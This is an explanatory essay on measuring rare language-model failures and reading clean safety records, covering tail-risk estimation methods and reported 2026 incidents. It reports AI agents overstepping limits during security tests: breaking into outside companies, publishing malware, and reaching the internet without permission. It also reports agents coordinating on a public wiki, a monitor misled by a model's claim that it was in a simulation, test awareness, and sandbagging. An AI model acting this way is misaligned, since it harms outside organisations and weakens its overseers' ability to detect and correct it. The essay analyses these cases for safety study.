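By the rule of three, it takes about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 1 conversation in 10 million. OpenAI puts the limit of its own experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a failure in 1 message in 10 million would happen more than 250 times a day.

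Safety training often makes harmful answers rare but not impossible. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave small open models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of them when it answered each once, always choosing its most likely next word. When it answered each request 10,000 times with the usual randomness, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests.

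Statistical physicists have long studied events too rare to observe directly. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) adapts some of their methods to a tiny language model that writes children's stories. Other researchers have applied related ideas to safety, and each approach replaces some of the missing observations with an assumption.

### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

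Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors* describes a jailbreak, a prompt that tries to get around a model's safeguards, which doesn't work in thousands of tests but works after a million attempts in real use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such cases. They estimate each prompt's probability *p* of causing a failure, rather than recording only whether it caused one. These estimates are useful even when no failures were observed, because some prompts came closer to causing one than others.

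They found that among the most dangerous prompts, −ln *p* shrinks by a roughly constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a 1 in 1 million chance of causing a failure, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. −ln *p* falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it keeps falling by a third, it will be 6.1 for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 4.1 for the worst in 100,000, which correspond to failure probabilities of about 0.2% and 1.7%.

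The researchers fit the trend to the ten most dangerous prompts in the test set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because measuring every harmful answer would have required much more computation.

The method assumes that future prompts will resemble the tested ones and that the trend will continue. An attacker who learns from each attempt violates the first assumption. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, a 2026 analysis of the method, concludes that it usually overestimates risk, which is the safer mistake. It can underestimate it when the test set contains no example of a rare but very dangerous kind of prompt, which is when a company most needs a warning.

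### Making failures common enough to count

Importance sampling, which Angell and colleagues use, estimates the failure rate for a single prompt. The researchers alter the model's internal activity to make it less safe, collect answers from this unsafe version, and give each harmful answer a weight:

weight = probability that the original model writes this answer / probability that the unsafe version writes it

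The original model's estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights divided by the number of answers. For example, suppose the unsafe version gives 100 harmful answers out of 500, and each is 2,000 times less likely to come from the original model. The estimate is 100 × (1/2,000) / 500, or 1 in 10,000. Sampling the original model directly would take about 10,000 answers to find one harmful answer.

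The same study shows why an estimate for one prompt is not enough. Angell and colleagues had another model reword the harmful requests without trying to get around any safeguards. Phi-4 had roughly a 1 in 1 million chance of complying when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance for one rewording of that request. Among millions of users, someone will probably use a wording that gets a harmful answer.

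Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz use a different trick, which starts from two versions of a model, one before and one after safety training. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), their paper, describes how to measure the change that training made to the probability of each next word and then push the model in the opposite direction, past its original state, until failures become common. The researchers count failures there and extrapolate back:

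ln(failure rate of the safe model) = ln(failure rate measured) − slope × steps back

In Reichherzer and colleagues' main example, the amplified model, 5.5 steps away from the safe model, failed 124 times in 1,024 attempts. If each step back divided the failure rate by five, the safe model would fail about once in 58,000 attempts. If each step divided it by six, the safe model would fail about once in 157,000, so a small error in the slope, the rate at which failures fall with each step, changes the estimate a lot. They estimate the slope from how strongly the probability of each failed answer responds to the amplification. Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, had earlier extrapolated along a similar path from measurements at several points.

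Splitting uses only the original model, so it does not need an unsafe one. Liu and colleagues have the model write many answers at once and pause at intervals. At each pause, they group the unfinished answers by signs of where each is heading, copy those in rare groups and drop some in common ones. They give each answer a weight and adjust it so that the totals stay correct. If an unfinished answer stands for 1 case in 1,000 and they make ten copies, each copy stands for 1 in 10,000.

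The estimates are right on average however the answers are grouped, but bad groups make them nearly useless. With random groups, 91% of runs on one prompt found no failures. With good groups, the average of 40 runs came within about 1% to 4% of the true rate, which was roughly 1 in 80,000. Single runs still varied by more than the rate itself, so one run could be badly wrong. Splitting the answers into groups also lets a company reuse them if it later widens its definition of harm, whereas an unsafe model built for the old definition may rarely produce the newly included harmful answers.

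These are the main assumptions and reported results:

| Method | What has to be true | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating from the worst prompts (Jones and colleagues) | Future prompts resemble the tested ones, and the trend continues | Within a factor of ten for 86% of misuse forecasts, from 900 prompts to 90,000 |
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | The unsafe version gives the same harmful answers as the original, and the grader recognises them | Matches direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers |
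| Amplification (Reichherzer and colleagues) | The logarithm of the failure rate changes in a straight line | Within a factor of three for 37 of 41 estimates, down to about 1 in 100,000 |
| Splitting (Liu and colleagues) | Unfinished answers show early signs of failure | Average estimates off by 14% to 26% for three harmful requests, with true rates of 0.25% to 3.8% |

The accuracy figures are not directly comparable, because the teams used different tasks and failure rates. Which method works best also depends on the failure. Reichherzer and colleagues found importance sampling slightly more accurate when a coding mistake could take only one form. When mistakes could take several forms, the amplified model sometimes failed to produce the forms that mattered. In one such case, the importance sampling estimate was almost 80 times too low, while the extrapolation estimate was within a third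 of the true rate. In another case, extrapolation gave an estimate eight times too low.

Still rarer events are harder to estimate. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared methods on events with probabilities from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 billion. The events were single words produced by very small models, so the true rates could be calculated by brute force. Methods that searched for prompts often found nothing and returned an estimate of zero, so a zero at these rates may mean only that the method failed. Another method consistently overestimated the risk. The paper's own method, a form of splitting inside the model, was closer on average, but its estimates varied more.

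None of these teams checked their estimates against real traffic. Williams and colleagues propose combining the two approaches by sampling risky conversations more often and then correcting the estimates for that oversampling. This could reveal rarer failures in situations users already bring to a model, but it would not help with a new ability, such as controlling a new kind of tool, if no past conversation gives the model a reason to use that ability.

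### Checking from outside with WildChat

Only OpenAI can run the full simulation, because the conversations are private. Outsiders can try it with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The people who wrote them got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, had newer OpenAI models answer about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the failure rates with those in real use.

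Forecasts from WildChat were better than one might expect, given that its conversations were two to three years old. In the main study, they were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 also showed up in the WildChat simulation, at a rate similar to the real one. But the forecasts were only moderately good at ranking models. For a given kind of failure, they identified the better of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

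Some forecasts missed by much more than the average. About 95% were within a factor of 11 of the observed rate, and forecasts were much worse for failures connected with tools and longer tasks. About two thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations contain at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting, so they give a model little chance to lie about work it was supposed to do. Outsiders usually cannot see a model's full chain of thought. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misalignment only from 3.6-fold to 4-fold, but made forecasts of concealed uncertainty about three times worse.

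Even a rough check could expose a large discrepancy. If a company reported a certain failure in 1 answer in 100,000 and an outsider's test with WildChat found it in 1 in 1,000, the company would need to explain the hundredfold difference. It might have a good explanation, since its users may ask different things, and an outsider using the API may not get the same safeguards as the company's customers. The known error rates also apply only to OpenAI's models, because no other company has published a similar comparison with its private data.

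Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each answer was misaligned. Eleven of the models also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations, and the two rankings of those models were almost identical. The researchers do not know whether this is because everyday failures predict dangerous ones or because Petri's overall score mostly reflects everyday failures too. They also acknowledge that a judge from OpenAI might favour OpenAI's models. Replacing GPT-5.4 with o3 barely changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so a judge from another company would be a better check.

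## AI break-ins found by rereading old logs in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The models were told to attack something in these tests, and OpenAI and Anthropic had turned off some of their products' usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. The number of break-ins is therefore a poor guide to how often they would happen in ordinary use.

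The break-ins show that an incident log can omit failures for months. Some were found only when people went back and searched the records, even though they happened during tests, where failures should be easiest to notice. The companies had chosen the tasks, could store everything the models did, and had no customers' privacy to protect.

### How one discovery led to others

On July 16, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets for other developers, announced that an AI agent had broken into part of its systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company itself detected the intrusion, largely with its own AI tools. The company reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), but did not know whose model was responsible.

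The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to check whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. According to its technical report, OpenAI learned that the intruder was its own models after a July 19 alert about unusual activity on its network. The alert led its security staff to a test that was still running. The staff found login credentials for Hugging Face among files that the models had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after its own break-in, so the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI (2026) made this public on July 21.

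OpenAI had come close to discovering the problem three times before. In late May an internal team saw models leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to a security test, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5, after the models had knocked out an internal service, investigators found that the models had also taken control of it. The security team made repairs, the tests resumed two days later, and within a week the models were inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know how significant the messages were.

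These warnings look clearer now than they would have among the other alerts a security team gets. But OpenAI had partial evidence of what happened in three places and nobody put it together, which shows that noticing and recording an event may not be enough.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The search began on July 23, and by the next day Anthropic had found three incidents, the earliest from April. They involved six runs, or about 1 in 23,500. Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open.

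The July search, which relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, missed a batch. Anthropic found the batch in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The batch contained a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

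Meta announced on August 5 that one of its models had hacked another company during a test (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Google confirmed three incidents on September 18, after the Wall Street Journal reported them. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) adds that Irregular, the security firm that built the tests in Anthropic's four incidents, also ran the tests at Google. Irregular confirmed that the same faults caused the incidents at Google and at other companies. So when one company found an incident, Irregular's other clients had a strong reason to search their own logs.

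For most of these incidents, the dates show how long the evidence went unread:

| Company | When the break-ins happened | When the company knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 21 |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | From April | July 24 | July 30 |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | September |
| Google | May | Late July, according to Irregular | September 18 |

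OpenAI disclosed six more incidents on September 16 and said it was introducing a new process for reporting safety problems internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

### What turns a log into a known incident

Before July 23, Anthropic had counted no such break-ins. At least four had happened, but nobody had searched for them. When failures are very unlikely to be detected, the incident count stays at or near zero however often they occur. Anthropic's clean record in June was therefore not good evidence that its tests were safely contained.

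Whether a company finds an incident in its logs depends on what it stores, who searches the logs and for what, whether the victim can detect the incident, and whether anyone has to disclose it.

A company can search old logs only if it has kept them. Anthropic still had transcripts from January, including the reasoning Claude wrote as it worked, so in August it could look for something nobody had thought to check at the time. If it had deleted test transcripts after 90 days, the record of the January incident would have been gone before the first search began.

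Someone also has to read the logs a company stores. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company watched some high-risk tests in real time but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. If that sample had been a random 5%, the chance that it included at least one of the six runs found in July would have been 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. Even if it did, the reviewer would still have had to recognise the break-in.

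What the searchers choose to look for matters just as much. In July they wanted every security test with internet access, but their method missed some. The January incident was not in the transcripts they selected, so reading those more carefully would not have found it. The September search covered far more transcripts, but its first stage would have excluded any break-in whose transcript showed no sign of internet access. A company's records also may not include tests that others run. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests, and Anthropic's four incidents do not include that one.

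Waiting for victims to report break-ins is an unreliable substitute for searching the logs. By the time of its July post, Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed a break-in. Hugging Face did notice one, but the intrusion was large, and Hugging Face is a technology company with its own security team.

A victim may also notice AI agents' activity without knowing where it came from. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, describes how AI agents began posting on a dormant German wiki for programmers in May 2026. On June 2 a moderator cleaned up the posts as spam. Two weeks later the agents made about 13,000 edits in one week, mostly to share answers to tasks. The moderator saw the evidence but had no reason to think it came from an AI company's training or testing.

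Outside researchers identified the activity in late August. Their report, collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, counts about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers believe OpenAI had noticed the activity and said nothing. Willison also presumes OpenAI shut the agents down when the posts stopped on June 22. The sudden stop alone is weak evidence of that, because a training run finishing would look the same from outside.

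Even when a company knows about an incident, the public may not find out. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) accuses Google of keeping quiet for months. Google confirmed the incidents four months after they happened, but Irregular says it told Google about them in late July, so outsiders can trace only about seven weeks of silence. Google did contact the organisations its model had broken into, which was the most urgent duty, but that did not help other companies that could have used the warning to check their own tests.

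In August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter to Meta that called for federal disclosure rules for tests of advanced models. A bill introduced in July, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to report certain serious events. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, points out that this duty would apply only outside structured testing, so it would not cover any of these break-ins. Some exemption is reasonable because testers provoke failures on purpose and a regulator has little use for thousands of reports of staged failures, but that reason no longer applies once a test harms someone outside it.

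### Estimating what a search missed

Anthropic's wider search found no fifth incident of similar severity, but it could have missed some. Reading a random sample of the roughly 472 million transcripts that the search did not flag would hardly help to estimate how many. If people read 3,000 of them and found no incidents, then by the rule of three, up to about 1 in 1,000 could still contain one, or about 472,000 in total.

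A better method is to have two teams search the same logs without sharing notes. Suppose one team finds 12 incidents, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second team found 6 of the first team's 12, so it seems to catch about half of all incidents. If its own 10 are half of the total, there are about 20:

12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the teams have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different incidents, so about four remain undiscovered. Ecologists call this method capture-recapture and use it to count animals. To count fish, for example, they mark and release some, then check what share of a later catch is marked.

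The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. If there were 35 incidents, two teams that found 12 and 10 of them would have six or more in common about 5% of the time. So the total could plausibly be from 16, if the teams have found everything, to about 35.

The method also assumes that the second team is no more likely to find an incident the first team found than any other incident. In practice, some incidents are easier for everyone to find. Suppose each team has a 90% chance of finding each of 10 obvious incidents in the logs, and a 10% chance of finding each of 30 subtle ones. Each team would find about 12 incidents (9 obvious and 3 subtle), and they would have about 8.4 in common. The estimate would be 12 × 12 / 8.4, or about 17, when the true number is 40.

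The method fails without warning if both teams miss every incident of one kind, because those incidents appear on neither list and don't affect the estimate, however many there are. Two teams that use the same search terms, or the same model to read the logs, will tend to miss the same incidents. Their lists will then overlap more, which makes the search look more complete than it is.

Anthropic's own searches have this problem because they were far from independent. The same company ran both, both relied on AI to sift the transcripts, both looked for internet access, and the people who designed the second search already knew about all four incidents it found. The first search, in July, had found three of those four, so the formula gives a total of 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, as if none had been missed.

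METR's investigation could provide a more independent check. Anthropic agreed to give METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information with it. METR also knows about the four incidents, so finding them again would show little. But if it searched widely with its own methods and found nothing new, that would be better evidence that there were no other incidents than the same result from another search by Anthropic.

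The other way to estimate what a search misses is to plant known examples. A company could stage 20 break-ins in a sealed copy of the internet, mix the transcripts with real ones and run its usual search. If the search finds 16 of the 20, it catches about 80%, so 8 real finds would suggest about 10 real incidents. Even if it finds all 20, it could still miss up to about 15% by the rule of three. The estimate applies only to incidents like the planted ones, and a company can't plant a kind of failure it hasn't thought of.

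Anthropic already knew about the four incidents, so they served as a test of its wider search. The search found all four, which is encouraging but proves little, because a search that catches only 47% of incidents would still find all four about one time in 20.

Anthropic also replayed the first three incidents through its monitoring systems. New monitors that block dangerous actions caught them reliably, but Anthropic had built these after the incidents to stop this kind of behaviour. Another monitor, which checks transcripts afterwards mainly for sabotage and extreme recklessness, would have caught two of the incidents but probably missed the worst one, in which Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. Claude had written repeatedly that its surroundings were a simulation, and the monitor treated this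 as true. When the researchers removed Claude's reasoning from the transcript, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

Hiding the reasoning from every monitor would not be a good general solution. In another of the incidents, the monitor raised a flag only because the model's reasoning described the harm. A company could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and review anything that either version flags, though this would produce more false alarms.

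### Anthropic's two explanations

Anthropic's first public explanation relied on the same written reasoning that later misled the monitor. In a July post, the company called the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs a test). On this account, Claude's instructions said there was no internet access, so it mistook the real systems it attacked for part of the exercise. The company also criticised how far Mythos 5 had gone, regardless of what the model believed.

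By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models' behaviour was misaligned. It said Claude had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and had been willing to risk harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were.

The new explanation came from experiments as well as from rereading the logs. The researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the information it had received during the incident, piece by piece. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly said so in its reasoning at only about 1% of its actions.

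In another experiment, the researchers restarted Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to its plan and added evidence that the target was real. The share of replays in which it mentioned that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the evidence, so a mistaken belief that everything was simulated can't fully explain its behavior. The belief does seem to have mattered somewhat, because the model always abandoned its original route when told plainly that the system was on the public internet. Anthropic found no sign that the model knew its reasoning was misleading.

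The experiments also weakened a reassuring part of the July account. Of the three models involved, only the newest had stopped after realising that its target was real. Anthropic had said this was consistent with more advanced models responding better, but warned against concluding much from three cases. When the researchers later replayed that moment many times, the same model stopped in only about 5% of the replays. This suggests that the log, though accurate, had recorded a single lucky outcome.

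Publishing early was still the right decision, because the affected organisations needed to know quickly and the disclosure gave other companies a reason to check their own tests. Most of the July facts about what the models had done held up, although the number of incidents rose from three to four. The explanation changed more, and the new one was less flattering to Anthropic. A company has an interest in blaming a faulty setup, which is easier to fix than a model's behaviour, so outsiders should be especially cautious when its first reading of its logs supports that explanation. They can treat the first count as a minimum, but should wait for experiments or an independent investigation before accepting the company's explanation of the cause.

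## A clean record as evidence against misalignment: Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

On August 14, 2026, two weeks after disclosing its first break-ins, Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the catastrophic risks from its models and covers the period to July 15. The report rates the risk from misalignment as low. Misalignment is a system's pursuit of aims or use of means that its developers and users did not intend. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) had rated this risk "very low but not negligible". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised the rating because of the recent cybersecurity incidents.

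The rating covers only extreme harm. Anthropic worries that a model given access to important systems by a company or government could tamper with them, making a later disaster more likely, for example by altering the results of safety research. The August report mainly discusses Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model known only as Model 2.

No AI model is known to have caused such a disaster, so there is no failure rate to calculate. Anthropic argues instead that its models probably lack the tendencies and abilities that would lead to one, and that it would probably notice if they had them.

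### The parts that depend on experience

Anthropic distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which would affect a model's behaviour across many kinds of task, from context-dependent misalignment, which would appear only in particular situations. These are its main claims:

| Anthropic's claim | How far it depends on experience in use and on monitoring |
|---|---|
| The models are unlikely to be good at secretly undermining oversight | Less than the others, because it concerns what the models can do |
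| Known kinds of misalignment are unlikely to do catastrophic harm | Heavily, because it relies on the misbehaviour seen so far |
| Severe pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely | Partly, because one of four supporting arguments is that earlier models showed none |
| Severe context-dependent misalignment that nobody has noticed is unlikely to do much harm | Partly, because it uses similar evidence and adds that the models' abilities are limited |
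| Anthropic would probably stop most attempts before they became catastrophic | Heavily, because it relies on monitoring |

The argument from earlier models is that the new models should behave like the old ones because Anthropic trained them in much the same way. If an old model had been severely misaligned across many tasks, someone would have noticed. Nobody did, so the new models are probably not severely misaligned either. The February report and Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an April assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, also cite experience with earlier models.

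This record is shorter than the number of conversations suggests. The question is how often training produces a dangerous model, so the record should be measured in trained models. A million conversations with one model all test the result of a single training process. If a company had trained 20 models and none was severely misaligned, the rule of three would still allow a chance of up to 15% that the next one would be. Even that limit assumes the models are independent, but they share methods and data.

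The models' work is also changing, and good behavior by a model with little access is weaker evidence about a model with a lot. In February, Anthropic considered serious harm very unlikely if models could not do complex technical tasks reliably and people reviewed their work closely, but highly plausible if models routinely did important technical work with very little oversight, as senior employees do. By August, its staff were using Model 2 heavily to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering tasks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

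The argument from monitoring has four steps. A misaligned model would probably make several attempts, many of them would happen where Anthropic is watching, monitoring would catch at least one, and the company could then prevent the worst. If 80% of attempts happen under monitoring and monitors catch half of those, the chance of catching any one attempt is 40%. Over five attempts, the chance of catching at least one is

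1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92%

But a model that needs only one attempt has a 40% chance of being caught, and one that acts only where it can tell there are no monitors has no chance of being caught. Anthropic (2025) made a similar point in a pilot risk report. Its evidence gave strong reassurance about harms that would require a model to work reliably for a long time without being detected, but less reassurance about harms from a single action.

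Monitors also have to be running for an empty log to count as evidence, because a monitor that is switched off records nothing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes another disclosure in the August report, that filters meant to stop models from helping to build biological weapons had not run on some traffic for eleven months. Those filters guard against misuse by people, not misalignment, but a misalignment monitor that was off would leave the same gap in the record.

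### METR's split verdict

METR had already run a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In October it published a review of Anthropic's August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, who wrote the review, thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low. Their main reason was that the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

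METR's reviewers also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR can agree with Anthropic that the risk is low and still criticize the methods behind that rating, just as someone can agree that it is about 20 degrees outside and still point out that the thermometer is stuck at 20. If Anthropic's methods would produce a rating of "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is high, the rating multiplies the odds that the risk is low by less than 1.4. METR agreed mostly because of what it knew about the models' abilities.

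The review also has limits. METR based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describes it as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review. A right of veto can create a selection effect, because readers never see the reviews that a company blocks, but this review evidently still included criticism. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

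METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May, when it reviewed the February report's section on automated research. It agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate. For example, Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion partly because there were no public reports of the model automating research in any key field.

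That is also an argument from silence, but a fairly good one, because many people were using Opus 4.6 and someone who got it to automate a field's research would probably have wanted to announce it. But users would not have reported a hidden tendency to sabotage safety research, because they would not have known about it.

### Putting a number on silence

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much silence is worth. Let *D* be the probability, before looking at the record, that a model has a dangerous tendency. Let *c* be the chance that such a model would still have a clean record. If a safe model always has a clean record, the probability that a model with a clean record is dangerous is

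*Dc* / (*Dc* + 1 − *D*)

Take a starting probability of 5%, chosen only for illustration. If a dangerous model would look clean 95% of the time, the probability after seeing a clean record is

(0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95) ≈ 4.8%

The clean record has hardly changed the estimate. If a dangerous model would look clean only 10% of the time, the same calculation gives about 0.5%, a tenfold reduction.

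The length of the record does not appear in this formula, so it matters only if a longer record makes *c* smaller. The statistics of rare failures assume that it does, because they treat each mile or conversation as another draw from the same distribution, so that any danger will eventually show up. This assumption is reasonable for a Waymo, which drives the same way whether or not anyone is counting its crashes, but not for a system that behaves differently when the stakes rise, when it gets new opportunities or when it believes that nobody is watching.

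Imagine a tendency that produces a visible failure in 1 task in 10,000. The middle column below assumes that a dangerous model never holds back. The right-hand column assumes a 50% chance that it would hold back throughout the record, perhaps because it expects someone to check its work. Both start from 5%:

| Tasks without a failure | Probability of a dangerous tendency if such a model never holds back | Probability if there is a 50% chance that it always holds back |
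|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| 10,000 | 1.9% | 3.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| 100,000 | 0.0002% | 2.6% |

The probability in the right-hand column never falls below about 2.6%, even if the record were clean across 481 million transcripts, the number searched for Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

A model can behave differently when it has new opportunities, even if it had no plan to do so and wasn't pretending to behave well before. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a hacking test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's July search of its own tests had found break-ins in about 1 run in 23,500. The two figures cover different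 models, tasks and kinds of misbehaviour, so their ratio means little, but the rate from Anthropic's tests would have been a very poor predictor of what happened in AISI's.

So the dispute is about *c*. Someone who trusts a clean record has to explain why a dangerous model would have been detected by now, and there are three main reasons to think it would have been.

### Models seldom suspect a test in ordinary use

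In OpenAI's simulation study, GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested for alignment in only 0.018% of real conversations. A model that does not suspect a test has no reason to behave better than usual, so its everyday behaviour is probably genuine.

But everyday conversations rarely give models a chance to do anything catastrophic, and when a test does, models often suspect they are being tested. In findings published with *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

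In the worst case, a dangerous model behaves well whenever it suspects a test. Suppose it would otherwise misbehave in 5% of test scenarios. If it never suspected a test, it would pass all 100 scenarios only about 0.6% of the time, and a clean result would lower the probability that the model is dangerous from 5% to 0.03%. If it suspected a test 96% of the time, it might misbehave in only about four of the 100 scenarios. It would then pass all of them about 82% of the time, and a clean result would lower the probability only from 5% to 4.1%.

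The real effect is probably smaller. A model that considers whether it is in a test may decide that it is not, or may not change its behaviour. Suspecting a test can even make behaviour worse, as in the break-ins, where Mythos 5's belief that it was in a simulation seems to have contributed to its attack. A company therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that real behaviour is always somewhat worse than test behaviour.

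If Mythos 5.2 is just as suspicious that it is being tested when it does important work inside a company, it may behave well there too. That suspicion would be a safeguard, but only until the model was sure it was not being tested.

The 96% figure means that the argument behind Anthropic's August rating would have weaker evidence if it were made about Mythos 5.2. The figure does not refute the rating itself, which covered earlier models. Anthropic had also listed among the report's limitations that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believed.

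### Small misdeeds would come before large ones

It would be strange for a model to behave perfectly for a year and then sabotage a laboratory. The 2026 incidents partly support this intuition, because Anthropic's earlier system cards had given some warning of them. The company attributed the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two tendencies described in those cards: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

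The warning did not prevent the break-ins, though, and some of them went unnoticed for months. NASA also had plenty of warning about its O-rings. An early misdeed reduces the danger only if somebody notices it, understands what it means and changes something.

The argument is also much stronger for reckless models than for strategic ones. A reckless model makes small mistakes as readily as large ones, but a model with a lasting aim would have reason to avoid small misdeeds, because they would achieve little and might lead its developers to retrain it. The break-ins looked reckless, and anyone who searched the transcripts could find the evidence. That is mildly reassuring about those models. But people can find only misdeeds that leave a trace, so the known cases would look mostly careless even if some careful ones had also occurred.

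Monitors that read a model's written reasoning might catch a plan to misbehave before the model acts on it, which would make *c* smaller even for a strategic model. This works only while the reasoning reflects what the model will do. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* highlights the August report's section on training that exposed models' reasoning to pressure from graders. A model that gets better scores for acceptable-looking reasoning may learn to write such reasoning regardless of what it then does.

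### Current models are too inconsistent to hide a tendency

This reason is the closest to METR's. Today's models make mistakes, and a model trying to conceal something would have to avoid them for a very long time.

Suppose a dangerous model has 1,000 opportunities to misbehave and tries to resist them all. If it slips once in 100 times and the company notices every slip, it has almost no chance of keeping a clean record. To have a 95% chance, it could slip no more than about once in 20,000 times, which would be hard for a system that misreads instructions. But detection matters as much as consistency. If the company notices only 5% of slips, the model that slips once in 100 times has a 61% chance of keeping a clean record, and seeing a clean record lowers a 5% probability that the model is dangerous only to 3.1%.

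There is good evidence that the models of mid-2026 were inconsistent. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, but it occasionally misunderstood subtle instructions. In a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

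A model could fake some limits on its capability by sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse than it can. Faking them everywhere would be difficult, because customers and the developer's own engineers are constantly trying to get its best work. Limited capability is therefore a better reason for reassurance than good behaviour, and METR was right to give it more weight.

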